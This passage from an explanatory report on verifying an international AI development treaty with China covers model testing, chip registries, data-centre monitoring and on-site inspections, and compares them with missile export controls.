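| Has China adopted the rules? | Read the published list | Read the published list |
| Has a company made a forbidden export? | Watch ports, shipments and buyers | Trace chips by their identification numbers; weights can leave over the internet |
| What can the product do? | Observe flight tests | Download and test a published model; ask for access to a closed one |
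| Does China limit its own programme? | The MTCR set no such limit | Count chips and inspect data centres |

Published models are the easiest to check. After 4 November, any foreign laboratory could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and measure its hacking skills. American engineers had no such access to the M-11 missile, so they could not test how far it flew with a lighter warhead. For closed models, testers must know that the model they are given is the one the company uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the test inside secure hardware that shows both sides which model is running without revealing its weights. They doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government, and add that the tests still miss many important properties.

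Counting chips works best for those the allies make. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip an identification number and recording each sale, and thinks reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start a registry. The delay in a chip's response to a signal could also show roughly where it is, since a response from China takes longer to reach a server in Europe than one from nearby. Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. More importantly, the registry would not include chips that China makes for itself unless China reported them.

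The draft treaty would require each member to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a cluster just below the limit would need two years at full speed to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. But 100 such clusters working together could do it in about a week. Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

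Foreign governments can look for large data centres without China's permission. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal them by their heat, and that power use gives a rough idea of how much computing they do. Neither shows what the computing is for, since a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run. Software that analyses chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where the operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who tries to disguise the work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes that cloud companies verify who rents large amounts of computing, but in China these would mostly be Chinese companies answering to Chinese officials.

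Inspectors would need to go inside a data centre to confirm that it is not training a banned model. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and repeat a sample of the recorded work in a second data centre that both sides trust. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups could still answer users' questions but could not train a large model together. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once. Most of the other methods need years of development, and Ansari finds that the methods most important for a treaty are generally the least mature.

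All of these inspections need the host's consent. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, and the IAEA took 13 years after its founding to agree on a model for comprehensive inspections. Taiwan might open its chip factories and data centres under a side agreement, as it has done with its nuclear facilities. China, by contrast, would be opening its own to a consortium of rivals that had excluded it and, if Belfield is right, meant to keep it behind.
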